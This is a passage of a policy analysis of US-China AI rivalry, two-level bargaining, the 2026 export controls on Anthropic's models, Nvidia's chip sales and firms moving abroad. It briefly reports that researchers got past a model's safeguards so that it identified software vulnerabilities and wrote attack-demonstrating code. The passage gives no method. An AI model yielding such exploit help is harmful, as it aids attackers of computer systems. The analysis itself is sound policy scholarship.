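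This is a good reason not to impose a strict speed limit unilaterally, but a weaker reason to have no law. Congress could pass limits that take effect only when China accepts equivalent ones, which would show Beijing that the president can deliver without restricting American labs first. Rules on testing and security against theft matter less to bargaining, because they mainly protect Americans and should not slow labs much. A lead might also fail to produce the expected concessions. A follower with little chance of winning safely may neglect safety, and Abiri's figures suggest that the leader may not stay ahead long enough to dictate terms.

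### Does mentioning China change support for regulation?

Washington insiders think the argument works. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America said in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The moratorium's failure is a counterexample. To measure the effect, researchers would have to show the same proposal to similar people with and without the China argument. No published experiment appears to have done this for rules on American AI labs, though related experiments have measured other effects.

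| Experiment | Participants | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI, published in 2019 | American public | An article urging investment to stay ahead of China, one of two articles on the dangers of an arms race, or no article | The "stay ahead" article had little effect on support for military AI or for cooperation with China |
| Schiff and Schiff, 2021 | About 7,300 state legislators | Emails with a story, expert information or only basic background | Stories raised engagement by 30 percent over the basic email |
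| Zhang and Zu, 2025 pilot | 199 Americans | Who owned a technology and how advanced it was | People were less willing to encourage technology from a foreign competitor |

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an experiment in which only one message made a clear difference. People who read Elon Musk's warning that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war agreed 27 percent less with investing more in military AI. But everyone in the study, including those who read no article, had first read that the United States and China were beginning an AI arms race. The experiment therefore tested an additional argument about China, and can't show how people respond when they first hear about the rivalry.

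Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*, studied legislators. Some received a story about competition with China, and others received one about a man police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. In both parties, stories about ethics attracted as much attention as those about economics and geopolitics. The researchers measured engagement by clicks on the linked material and sign-ups for or attendance at a webinar, so a legislator who clicked on a story but disagreed with it would also have counted as engaged.

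Zhang and Zu, in *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, asked whether the government should encourage or restrict a technology, which is closer to regulation. But the rivalry in their experiment concerned who owned the technology, so it provides little evidence on whether fear of China makes people more lenient toward American firms. *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States* offers some indirect support for the mechanism. Messages about the threat from China moved Democrats' and Republicans' foreign policy preferences in parallel, whoever delivered them, but the study was not about AI.

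Polls show that Americans care about the AI race but still want regulation. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 people, 72 percent rated the importance of American leadership in AI at least 6 out of 10 (RAND, *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, 2025). Another poll made 2,702 registered voters choose between leadership and regulation (Swartz, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, 2026). A majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead, and more Republicans favored regulation than opposed it.

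Every voter in that poll saw the tradeoff, so we can't infer from it how many more would have supported strict rules if nobody had mentioned China. The argument could have reduced support by 2 points or 20 and still left a majority. Voters also don't decide what happens to a bill in committee, where a few undecided legislators may matter more. A better experiment would give legislative staff one of three versions of the same rule: one without any mention of China, one with a warning that China would benefit, and one that also bound Chinese labs. If support fell in the second version and recovered in the third, fear of China would be an obstacle to domestic regulation but not necessarily to a treaty.

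## Using foreign rivalry to restrain firms at home

Officials who want to restrain AI companies can cite China too. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, saying that Chinese or Russian military intelligence might use them. Putnam described two ways that events abroad can change what a government can do at home, although he drew them mainly from talks among allies.

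### Linkage and reverberation

In synergistic linkage, a leader makes an international deal that gives domestic players an option they could not have had otherwise. Putnam's example is the American fight over oil prices. Suppose most legislators oppose lifting price controls, but some would agree to it in return for more jobs in export industries. They cannot create those jobs themselves because the jobs depend on foreign demand. If the president persuades foreign governments to stimulate their economies, the exchange becomes possible and those legislators switch sides, even though their preferences have not changed.

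A speed limit on AI could gain support in the same way. Imagine that 40 of 100 senators would vote for a limit on American labs alone, 35 would oppose any limit, and 25 would support one only if it also bound Chinese labs. A domestic bill would get 40 votes, but a limit the president negotiated to cover both countries would get 65. That is enough to pass an ordinary law, even if ending debate takes 60 votes, but two short of the 67 needed to approve a treaty.

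In reverberation, pressure or messages from abroad change domestic opinion directly. People may go along because offending foreigners could hurt them later, or because they are unsure and an outside opinion persuades them. One German who was slow to support the 1978 stimulus plan explained that even the Bank for International Settlements, a cautious organization of central bankers, had ended up supporting it.

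Foreign pressure can also cause a backlash, which Putnam expects more often when the public sees the source as an adversary. A public demand from Beijing that Washington restrain OpenAI would probably help OpenAI. A Chinese offer to accept the same limits would be more useful to Americans who want a slowdown, because a senator who dislikes the Chinese government can still vote for a reciprocal limit.

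Both mechanisms need a group at home that already wants the policy, or would want it on the new terms. Each leader at the Bonn summit had such a group. Dieter Hiss, who prepared the summit for the German government, later wrote that such meetings change national policy only insofar as they move public opinion and political groups. Often that is enough to turn a strong minority into a bare majority. Without such a minority, a foreign government can still make threats or offer payments, but it has no domestic group to strengthen.

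### American pressure on Japan

In Japanese politics, *gaiatsu* means using foreign pressure to bring about change at home (The Diplomat, *The 2-Level Game in Japan's Agriculture Trade Negotiations*, 2023). *Two-level games and bargaining outcomes* (Schoppa, 1993) asked why it succeeds in some cases but not others. The Structural Impediments Initiative, a set of talks that began in 1989, suited the question well because Washington pressed Tokyo on five issues at once: public investment, retailing, land policy, anticompetitive business practices and *keiretsu*, groups of companies that own shares in one another and favor each other in business. Since the same two governments negotiated all five, the overall balance of power between them can't explain why the results differed.

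The Americans got the most on public investment and retailing. Japan promised 430 trillion yen of public investment over ten years. It also set a limit of about a year on a procedure that small shopkeepers had used to delay the opening of large stores. The Americans achieved very little on *keiretsu*. *Bargaining with Japan* (Schoppa 1997) also covers the later talks under President Clinton. Neither his administration nor the earlier one managed to end Japan's anticompetitive practices.

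The difference lay largely in how much support there was for each demand inside Japan. Many politicians in the governing party wanted more public works, but the Finance Ministry tightly controlled total spending. Consumers and large retailers stood to gain from more big stores, but officials had mostly settled the matter with small shopkeepers and their political allies. American pressure turned both issues into national questions and drew in people whom the usual process had left out, which Schoppa calls participation expansion. It could do little about *keiretsu*, because few people in Japan, inside the government or outside it, wanted what the Americans were asking for.

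Schoppa also describes alternative specification, in which foreigners present their preferred policy as the answer to a problem that people at home already recognize. Both strategies seem relevant to AI. A few firms and officials have made most of the decisions about frontier models, while polls show broad support for regulation, so talks with Beijing could bring in groups that have had little say. But Japan was an ally that relied on the United States for its defense, and even there American pressure became less effective. Schoppa (1999) notes that Japan was arguably the country most responsive to American trade pressure through the end of the 1980s, after which this changed sharply.

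### Italy's outside constraint

Italian officials went further and sought out foreign constraints, a strategy known as the *vincolo esterno* (external constraint). In negotiations with the IMF in 1974 and 1977, Italian conservatives used the Fund's demands to get policies they could not have passed on their own. Putnam cites the economist Luigi Spaventa, who argued that the unions and the Communists also favored austerity and found the IMF's demands useful in dealing with their own members.

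Dyson and Featherstone (1996), in *Italy and EMU as a 'Vincolo Esterno'*, analyze the Italian negotiators of Europe's monetary union as players in a two-level game, and their subtitle includes the phrase "empowering the technocrats". Under the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, a country that wanted to join the common currency had to keep its budget deficit to about 3 percent of national output. Italy's was around 10 percent. Treasury and central bank officials who had long wanted smaller deficits could now tell parliament that Italy would be excluded if it didn't reduce its deficit. The government cut spending, introduced a special "tax for Europe", reported a deficit of 2.7 percent for 1997 and joined the euro with the first group of countries.

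The threat of exclusion worked because Italians wanted to join the euro. According to Notermans and Piattoni, in *Two Decades of Italian Euro-Membership*, citizens who distrusted their politicians hoped that Europe would save the country, while members of the elite thought Italy ungovernable and wanted an outside power to force reforms. But the threat ended once Italy had joined. Its debt remained high, and economists still disagree about whether the constraint made the country's long stagnation worse. An AI agreement would have the same weakness if countries received its main reward, such as access to advanced chips, as soon as they signed.

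### The restrictions of June and July 2026

No foreign government asked Washington to restrain its labs in 2026. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that invites developers to show the government new models before releasing them. The order states that its section on model releases does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

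A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners who defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack.

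The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Rozenshtein (2026) summarizes both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks said that the bypass could help make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said a tester had found a narrow bypass that exposed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find.

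At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

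Less than two weeks later, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and knew it might have to stagger the launch. But it did not expect the government to approve each customer and allow only about 20 at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

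| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Binding license requirement, June 12 | White House request, reported June 25 |
| Legal basis | Export controls | None, since OpenAI agreed to the request |
| Limited access | Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and agencies, from June 26 | GPT-5.6 for about 20 approved partners, from June 26 |
| General access | Fable 5, July 1 | GPT-5.6, July 9 |
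| Main concessions | A stricter filter, earlier government access to new models, and staff and computing power for government testing | A limited launch, further government tests and technical staff in Washington |

Anthropic's new filter blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests. Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30 after the company promised to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

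Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after talks with the administration (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026). A White House official denied that the government had cleared the model, telling Axios that companies alone decide when to release their products (*Scoop*, 2026). But in July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that companies now know the department has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process (S&P Global, 2026). After what had happened to Anthropic, OpenAI had good reason to treat a government request as more than a request.

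### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a license for a particular export. The Commerce Department had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. For this letter, Lutnick relied on a regulation about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, and on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the 2018 power before (Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

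Neither power fits the case well. The regulation concerns a defined set of countries, but the order applied to both a British hospital and a Russian intelligence officer. Fable's users also send it questions and get answers without receiving the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is probably not a "release" of technology, because the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

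The government could reply that a foreign lab can ask a model enough questions to train a copy on the answers. The essay counters that programmers can also reconstruct source code from finished software, with difficulty, yet the rules do not treat giving such software to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein finds the legal theory plausible on its face. But he points out that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, and that it thought the bill necessary because the controls had not traditionally covered such access. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23, a week before Lutnick withdrew it.

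Lutnick took two products off the market within hours and without Congress, so a president implementing an agreement with China may have more control over the labs than their voluntary arrangements suggest. But export law applies when technology leaves the country or reaches a foreigner. It would not stop a team of Americans from training a more powerful model in Texas, though it could bar their foreign colleagues from working on it. It would also be odd to carry out a bargain with Beijing under a regulation aimed at Chinese military intelligence.

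### Reason, instrument or justification?

Foreign rivalry gave the government both a legal means of restraining firms and an official reason for doing so. The June order had ruled out licensing and Congress had passed no law on model releases, so export controls, which require a foreign user, were the most obvious binding power available. Lutnick justified them by writing that the models might reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern.

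It is harder to say whether rivalry was the actual reason. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, so officials could reasonably worry about hostile governments using it. But an American criminal could have used the same bypass, and the order did not restrict American users. Anthropic also reports that every other model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the attack in Amazon's report. If so, cutting off Fable denied Chinese intelligence little it did not already have. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but it named the models, so others could check.

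Retaliation is another possible motive for the export order. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance and autonomous warfare, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. But the administration then restricted OpenAI over similar cyber concerns, so retaliation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Anthropic may have received an order, and OpenAI only a request, because Anthropic was less cooperative. Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), while OpenAI went along.

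Officials probably feared misuse by anyone and cited foreign users partly because the law gave them power over foreign access. Some people in the administration already wanted to act. In July, Axios reported that officials who championed deregulation in public admitted in private that a completely hands-off approach was untenable. The case resembles the Japanese one in this respect, except that a foreign threat took the place of foreign pressure.

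Beijing has used the rivalry to restrain Chinese firms as well. In the summer of 2025 its internet regulator questioned Nvidia about alleged security risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and officials discouraged companies from buying it. In September the regulator reportedly told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip. Many Chinese AI developers preferred Nvidia's hardware, but industrial planners and domestic chip makers wanted them to buy Chinese. Lutnick may have helped the planners by saying on television that the United States should sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology, which Chinese leaders reportedly found insulting. If those reports are right, foreign pressure produced the backlash that Putnam described.

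### Asking for an agreement that binds competitors

A lab can also want an international agreement because it would restrain competitors at home. Experts told Nolan that no company can credibly slow down alone, and that labs want a neutral, government-backed system that verifies a slowdown and holds every company to the same rules. Congress could provide this for American firms by itself, but some legislators, like the 25 senators in the earlier example, will not vote for limits that leave Chinese labs unrestricted. A treaty with China may therefore be the only way for Anthropic to get limits on OpenAI.

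The June order gave Anthropic another reason to want common rules. For two weeks it could not sell its best models, while OpenAI continued to sell GPT-5.5, which Anthropic said could find the same flaws. When Fable returned, Anthropic asked for regulation that would apply equally to all frontier developers. It also hoped its new arrangements with Washington would be the start of a template for global coordination.

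A lab loses very little by asking for an agreement, however, so even one that opposes limits might do it. In the two-firm example with a hazard of 2 percent a year, each firm is worth 25 years of current profit if both race and 16.7 if a rule makes both pace. Suppose that a firm's call for a treaty raises the chance of getting one by 5 percentage points, but lowers the chance of an equally strict domestic law by 10 points because legislators decide to wait for the talks. The firm expects to lose about 0.4 years of profit from the higher chance of a treaty and gain about 0.8 from the lower chance of a domestic law, so it should call for a treaty even though it doesn't want one.

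At a hazard of 6 percent, each firm would gain 4.2 years of profit from either rule, so the same call would cost it about 0.2 years on balance. A firm that wants limits should therefore avoid letting its support for a treaty weaken the case for a domestic law. The numbers are invented and leave out Chinese labs, but they suggest testing whether a lab wants limits by seeing if it backs the kind of conditional law described earlier, which would bind it once China accepts equivalent limits. A lab that did so would give up some of its freedom to change its mind, including after it falls behind a rival or gets a new chief executive.

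A lab is stalling if it says that nothing can start until China signs, or if it extends this condition to rules that have little to do with the race, such as those on protecting models from theft. The July staff statement is harder to classify because it asked for the tools needed to slow down, not for a slowdown. Inspectors need such tools, and developing them could take years, so preparation is not stalling in itself, but it becomes stalling if nobody provides money or sets a deadline.

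### How security powers can damage an agreement

Officials can use security powers arbitrarily because they have to explain little. Kessler told the House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked whether the department had tested all models against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved Mythos users "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Beijing could reasonably ask whether an American promise that depended on such powers would survive a change of commerce secretary.

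Officials could also favor some firms over others. Quartz (2026) reports that Altman told employees the government was approving access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes critics' fear that, without published criteria or a right of appeal, the government could decide which companies may reach the market. Bove adds that a hostile administration could have disrupted Anthropic's plan to go public.

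This kind of leverage would make the AI labs' opinions less useful in a ratification debate. The directors of the nuclear weapons laboratories influenced the test ban vote because senators took their doubts seriously. If the Commerce Department can switch off an AI lab's best product, senators may not know whether the lab's chief executive endorses an agreement because inspections would work or because the president wants it.

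Using China as the justification can also make Americans less willing to sign any agreement with China. On the day Lutnick lifted the controls, CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons. In the earlier strictness example, a deal was possible only if American officials put the chance of Chinese compliance at 50 percent or higher. Repeated warnings about Chinese intelligence could push their estimate below that level, even if nothing had changed in China.

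The order also worried America's friends. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI. If European governments respond by building frontier labs, a later agreement will have to cover more companies and satisfy more governments. Congress could avoid some of these problems by passing a law that lets the government block a dangerous model regardless of who might misuse it, because officials would no longer need a foreign enemy to justify acting.

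## Firms that act on both sides of the border

Putnam's account mostly treats a firm as a domestic player that lobbies its own government and leaves diplomats to deal with foreign ones. AI companies often go beyond this role. Several have signed declarations with foreign governments, Nvidia has sold chips to both leading rivals, the United States and China, and a lab that dislikes one country's rules can try to train its models in another.

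### Three channels and a third level

*Beyond two-level games* (Knopf, 1993) objects that Putnam's approach fails to distinguish between different kinds of contact across borders and neglects allies. Putnam and his followers knew about such contacts but concentrated on how leaders could exploit them. Knopf separates three channels by who deals with whom. The AI examples below are modern additions.

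| Channel | Who deals with whom | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Transgovernmental | Officials of one government with officials of another | National testing institutes that share their methods |
| Transnational | Private groups in different countries | American and Chinese researchers who discuss safety |
| Cross-level | A private group in one country with the government of another | An American lab that signs a declaration with France |

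The third level consists of allies. Knopf tested the scheme on the US-Soviet talks of the 1980s over intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The new American missiles were going to Western Europe, where large crowds protested against them. In 1981 President Reagan proposed the zero option, under which the United States would cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped its own missiles of this type. The British campaigner E. P. Thompson replied, "yes, but MORE".

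Knopf concludes that allied officials and European protesters pushed the Reagan administration into making this offer. The protesters worked partly through their own governments, as they would in a two-level game, but they also directly strengthened one side of the argument inside the administration.

The case suggests that domestic groups can influence what governments propose, not only whether a finished text wins support, and that some of these channels tend to produce large changes in the negotiators' positions. One case can't establish either claim. Of the 23 officials Knopf interviewed, 17 brought up the missile talks or European pressure unprompted, but this is better evidence that the pressure worried them than that it decided policy.

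The first claim matters more for AI. Analysts using a two-level model usually start with a proposed agreement and ask whether it would pass at home. But a firm that helps foreign governments write the proposal can keep out limits it dislikes, so it never has to oppose them at home.

### Firms as signatories

Around the time of the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced. Each company promised to publish a safety framework that defined intolerable risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its own thresholds.

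The governments soon lost interest in the companies' voluntary safety commitments. At the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, the focus moved from safety to AI adoption, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. The official statement, reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit*, merely "note[s]" the voluntary commitments from earlier summits. Companies' safety frameworks were discussed only at what RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes as hastily organized events in hotels around the city. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute thought the summit should have made the commitments mandatory, according to a column in Deccan Herald.

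On November 9, 2026, governments and companies signed the same text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups. A day later, the list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but left out one of the original companies, Japan's Sakana AI, without explanation. Both lists include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and France's Mistral AI.

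The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions on the Paris Call, but the United States did not sign it. China, Google and Meta did not sign it either, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the Paris Call and the White House accord of September. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed only the accord, which President Trump called "morally binding", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

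In the Paris Call, developers of frontier models promise to disclose what their models can do and what risks they know of. They also promise to build ways of shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. They promise to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, and all the signatories agree to work on common evaluation methods and on reports of serious incidents.

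The text sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked enforcement power. The version in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) calls for urgent results on verification, a word missing from the same passage in the Canadian version. However, the declaration creates no inspectorate. Its contents are close to the tests and incident reports that firms probably resist least. We would expect this if companies influence the agenda, although governments may also have preferred an easy first step.

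The declaration relies on all three cross-border channels. It encourages national testing bodies to cooperate, asks companies to consider sharing warnings with one another, and has American labs make promises to foreign governments. Adding these channels to the two-level account is enough to make it fit this case. Anthropic and OpenAI can promise France that they will test their own models, but they can't commit the United States to anything or bind Google. They can also break the promise without a vote in Congress.

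Such promises may still affect a later treaty, sometimes unhelpfully. In the strictness example, a government that gives firms a weight of 1.5 can sign any agreement up to 4. Suppose firms already keep voluntary promises equal to a strictness of 1.5. By its own weighting, the government is then 3.75 better off than with no limits at all. A treaty at 3 would leave it only 3 better off, so it would refuse that treaty and any other above 2.5.

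Here the firms' promises make a treaty harder to sign because they improve the outcome without one. The opposite could happen if practice makes stricter rules easier to follow, as it may have for the chemical makers who tried out inspections in their own plants. If firms ignore their promises, neither effect occurs.

### A chip maker that sells to both rivals

Nvidia wants to sell chips in both the United States and China, and both governments have interfered. In April 2025 Washington halted exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier American limits. Three months later it told Nvidia that exports could resume (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

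In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200 chip. Jensen Huang, who then led Nvidia, had brokered the arrangement with him, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff.

Huang argued that the sales served the national interest. In April 2026 he said conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". He also warned that restrictions could help Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese competitor, build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic's Amodei disagreed and argued that the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them.

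Each company's position fits its business. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs, which could use Nvidia's chips to catch up. Nvidia competes with Huawei, which gains customers whenever Washington keeps Nvidia out of the Chinese market. An agreement that opened that market in return for limits on AI might offset some of the sales Nvidia would lose in a slowdown.

Chips could therefore serve as a side payment to Beijing and to an American company at the same time. In the earlier example, a government that counts firms' money double was 3 short of signing a deal at strictness 3. Suppose the deal also allows chip sales that are worth 3 to Nvidia. The government counts this as 6, which more than closes the gap. But if stronger Chinese competition costs American labs 2, and the public loses 1 in security, the government subtracts 4 for the labs and 1 for the public, and is still 2 short. Whether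 chip sales widen the American win-set depends on how much other firms and the public lose.

The two-level account can treat Nvidia as a domestic player in both countries, though models of lobbying would need some changes. In Grossman and Helpman's model, each lobby deals only with its own government, but Nvidia can talk to both. In July 2025, Huang met China's commerce minister in Beijing while the company was trying to restart its sales in China. Nvidia also needs both governments to agree to those sales, because an American license is worth little if Chinese officials tell customers not to buy.

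Nvidia can also stop selling chips to China. On November 17, 2026, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips there. It had sold $2.4 billion of them in the latest quarter, about 2 percent of its revenue. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the halt raised doubts about a licensing agreement that Washington and Beijing had negotiated. Nvidia left Chinese data center sales out of its next forecast, according to Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026).

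Kress did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). New American export rules had come out the day before. A scandal surrounding Huang had also added political pressure by renewing the debate over whether Washington does enough to keep advanced chips from China, according to PBS News' *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access* (2026). Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Harvey Jones, the new chair of Nvidia's board, as saying that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace".

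Whatever the reason, the halt shows a weakness in using chips as a side payment. An export license permits a sale but does not require one. If American negotiators had promised China chips in return for limits on Chinese labs, Beijing could have lost the chips without any official revoking a license. Putnam's broad definition of ratification covers this case, because the U.S. government would have depended on a domestic firm that declined to carry out the deal. To make such a promise credible, Washington might have to buy the chips itself or sign a supply contract with Nvidia.

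### Firms that can move

A firm that can leave a country raises a harder problem. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation*, describe a game between governments and technology companies with three steps:

1. A government decides whether to regulate a technology inside its borders.
2. Companies comply, withdraw from the market or evade the rule. Evasion means moving the regulated activity to a country with looser rules while still trying to serve customers in the first one.
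3. The government tolerates the evasion or extends its rules to activities abroad.

In 2018, Congress required American companies to hand over data sought under a warrant, wherever they stored it. A court had earlier ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI the emails it kept in Europe.

Companies anticipate the third step when they choose at the second. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a firm earns 20 from a country's market. Obeying a new rule would cost it 10, and moving the regulated work abroad would cost it 4. The rule would prevent 5 in harm to the public. If enforcing the rule abroad costs the government 3, which is less than the harm, it will enforce the rule, and a firm that has moved must pay for compliance as well as the move. If enforcement abroad costs 7, the government will not enforce the rule against a firm that has moved.

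| Case | Firm's profit if it complies | If it moves | If it withdraws | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement abroad costs 3 | 10 | 6 | 0 | Complies |
| Enforcement abroad costs 7 | 10 | 16 | 0 | Moves |
| Enforcement abroad costs 7, and moving costs 15 | 10 | 5 | 0 | Complies |
| Enforcement abroad costs 3, and compliance costs 25 | −5 | −9 | 0 | Withdraws |

If firms differ in how easily they can move, some will comply while others evade the rule. A government that expects most of them to leave may not regulate at all. These results match the four local outcomes that Lancieri and colleagues identify: no regulation, compliance, a mixture of compliance and evasion, and withdrawal.

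The numbers also help show whether a threat to move is credible. In the first case, the firm might threaten to move, but it would lose 4 by doing so. A government that knows the firm's costs can ignore the threat, while one that does not might weaken the rule unnecessarily. Lancieri and colleagues observe that actual evasion seems fairly rare, partly because companies know that governments can respond.

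When several governments regulate at once, a firm can share its gains with a country that offers looser rules. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Ireland, which attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation while other members of the European Union bore some of the costs. The outcome depends on how much governments disagree and how much companies lose by making different products for different countries.

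| Global outcome | When it is likely | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Several local regimes | Rules differ, but adapting products is cheap | Consumer protection |
| Harmonization | Differences are costly and governments can bridge them | Review of international mergers |
| One country's rules spread | Firms prefer a single product and other governments don't object | Apple's use of USB-C chargers outside Europe |
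| Fragmentation | Governments insist on their own rules whatever the cost | Google's and Meta's exit from China |

Lancieri and colleagues expect AI rules to be fragmented, with occasional bursts of cooperation, because too much is at stake for any major power to let another write the rules. This forecast is plausible but hard to test, since almost any mixture of conflict and agreement would fit it. In a 2025 summary of their argument, they add that President Trump's deregulation in January of that year may have invited companies to move work to the United States. They also note that Meta and Apple had delayed or avoided launching AI models in Europe.

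Firms can move abroad, which creates a problem that another diplomatic channel between Washington and Beijing cannot fix. Suppose the two governments agree to limit training runs on their own territory, and both comply. A lab then sets up a subsidiary in a third country and carries out a larger training run there. The agreement has failed to slow the race, even though neither government has defected, voluntarily or involuntarily. Analyzing this case requires a model in which firms choose a location after governments choose their rules, and in which other countries can compete to host them.

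An analyst can combine the two models by first using the regulation game to predict how many labs would leave under a proposed limit, and how much of the limit's benefit would be lost as a result. In the two-level game, that prediction then becomes part of what each legislator expects from the deal. If legislators expect many labs to leave, they may reject a limit they would have accepted if the labs could not move.

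### How much governments still control

The main reply is that governments control territory, chips and licenses, so firms remain domestic players in the decisions that matter most. The regulation game itself supports this, since Lancieri and colleagues argue that evasion is hardest for companies that depend on large physical assets, which the state can seize. A frontier lab needs data centers, electricity and many thousands of chips. Moving these abroad is harder than it was for Google to avoid European copyright law by scanning books in the United States.

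In 2025 and 2026, Washington stopped H20 exports without Nvidia's consent and made Anthropic withdraw two models. It could also refuse to license chips for a data center that a lab wanted to build abroad. A treaty could make each government responsible for its companies' foreign subsidiaries, which would close the gap in the earlier example if officials could find the training runs.

The reply is convincing for new training runs that need large clusters of chips, but less so for existing models. A company can copy a trained model to another country much faster than it can build a data center, and it can't recall an open model. The reply would also be weaker if labs needed fewer chips. Lancieri and colleagues expected good data to become a tighter constraint than computing power, and data are easier to move. Companies can also influence how governments use their legal powers, as Huang's role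 in the H200 arrangement suggests.

No single government controls the chips, either. Nvidia designs its processors in the United States, but a Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of them, and advanced factories need machines from the Netherlands and Japan. Both countries signed the Paris Call, while the United States did not. Knopf's third level may therefore matter more for AI than his three channels. If Washington promised Beijing that it would limit everyone's supply of chips, or guarantee some for China, keeping the promise would depend on allied governments, which have their own companies to satisfy.

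## The US-China talks of 2026 as a test

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. By late November their governments had announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents, and American officials had described a pledge on military AI. No government text limited what a lab may build or how fast. The two-level account easily explains this modest result, but the talks may be a weak test of it, because explanations that ignore firms and legislatures would lead us to expect much the same.

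### The May summit and a stalled executive action

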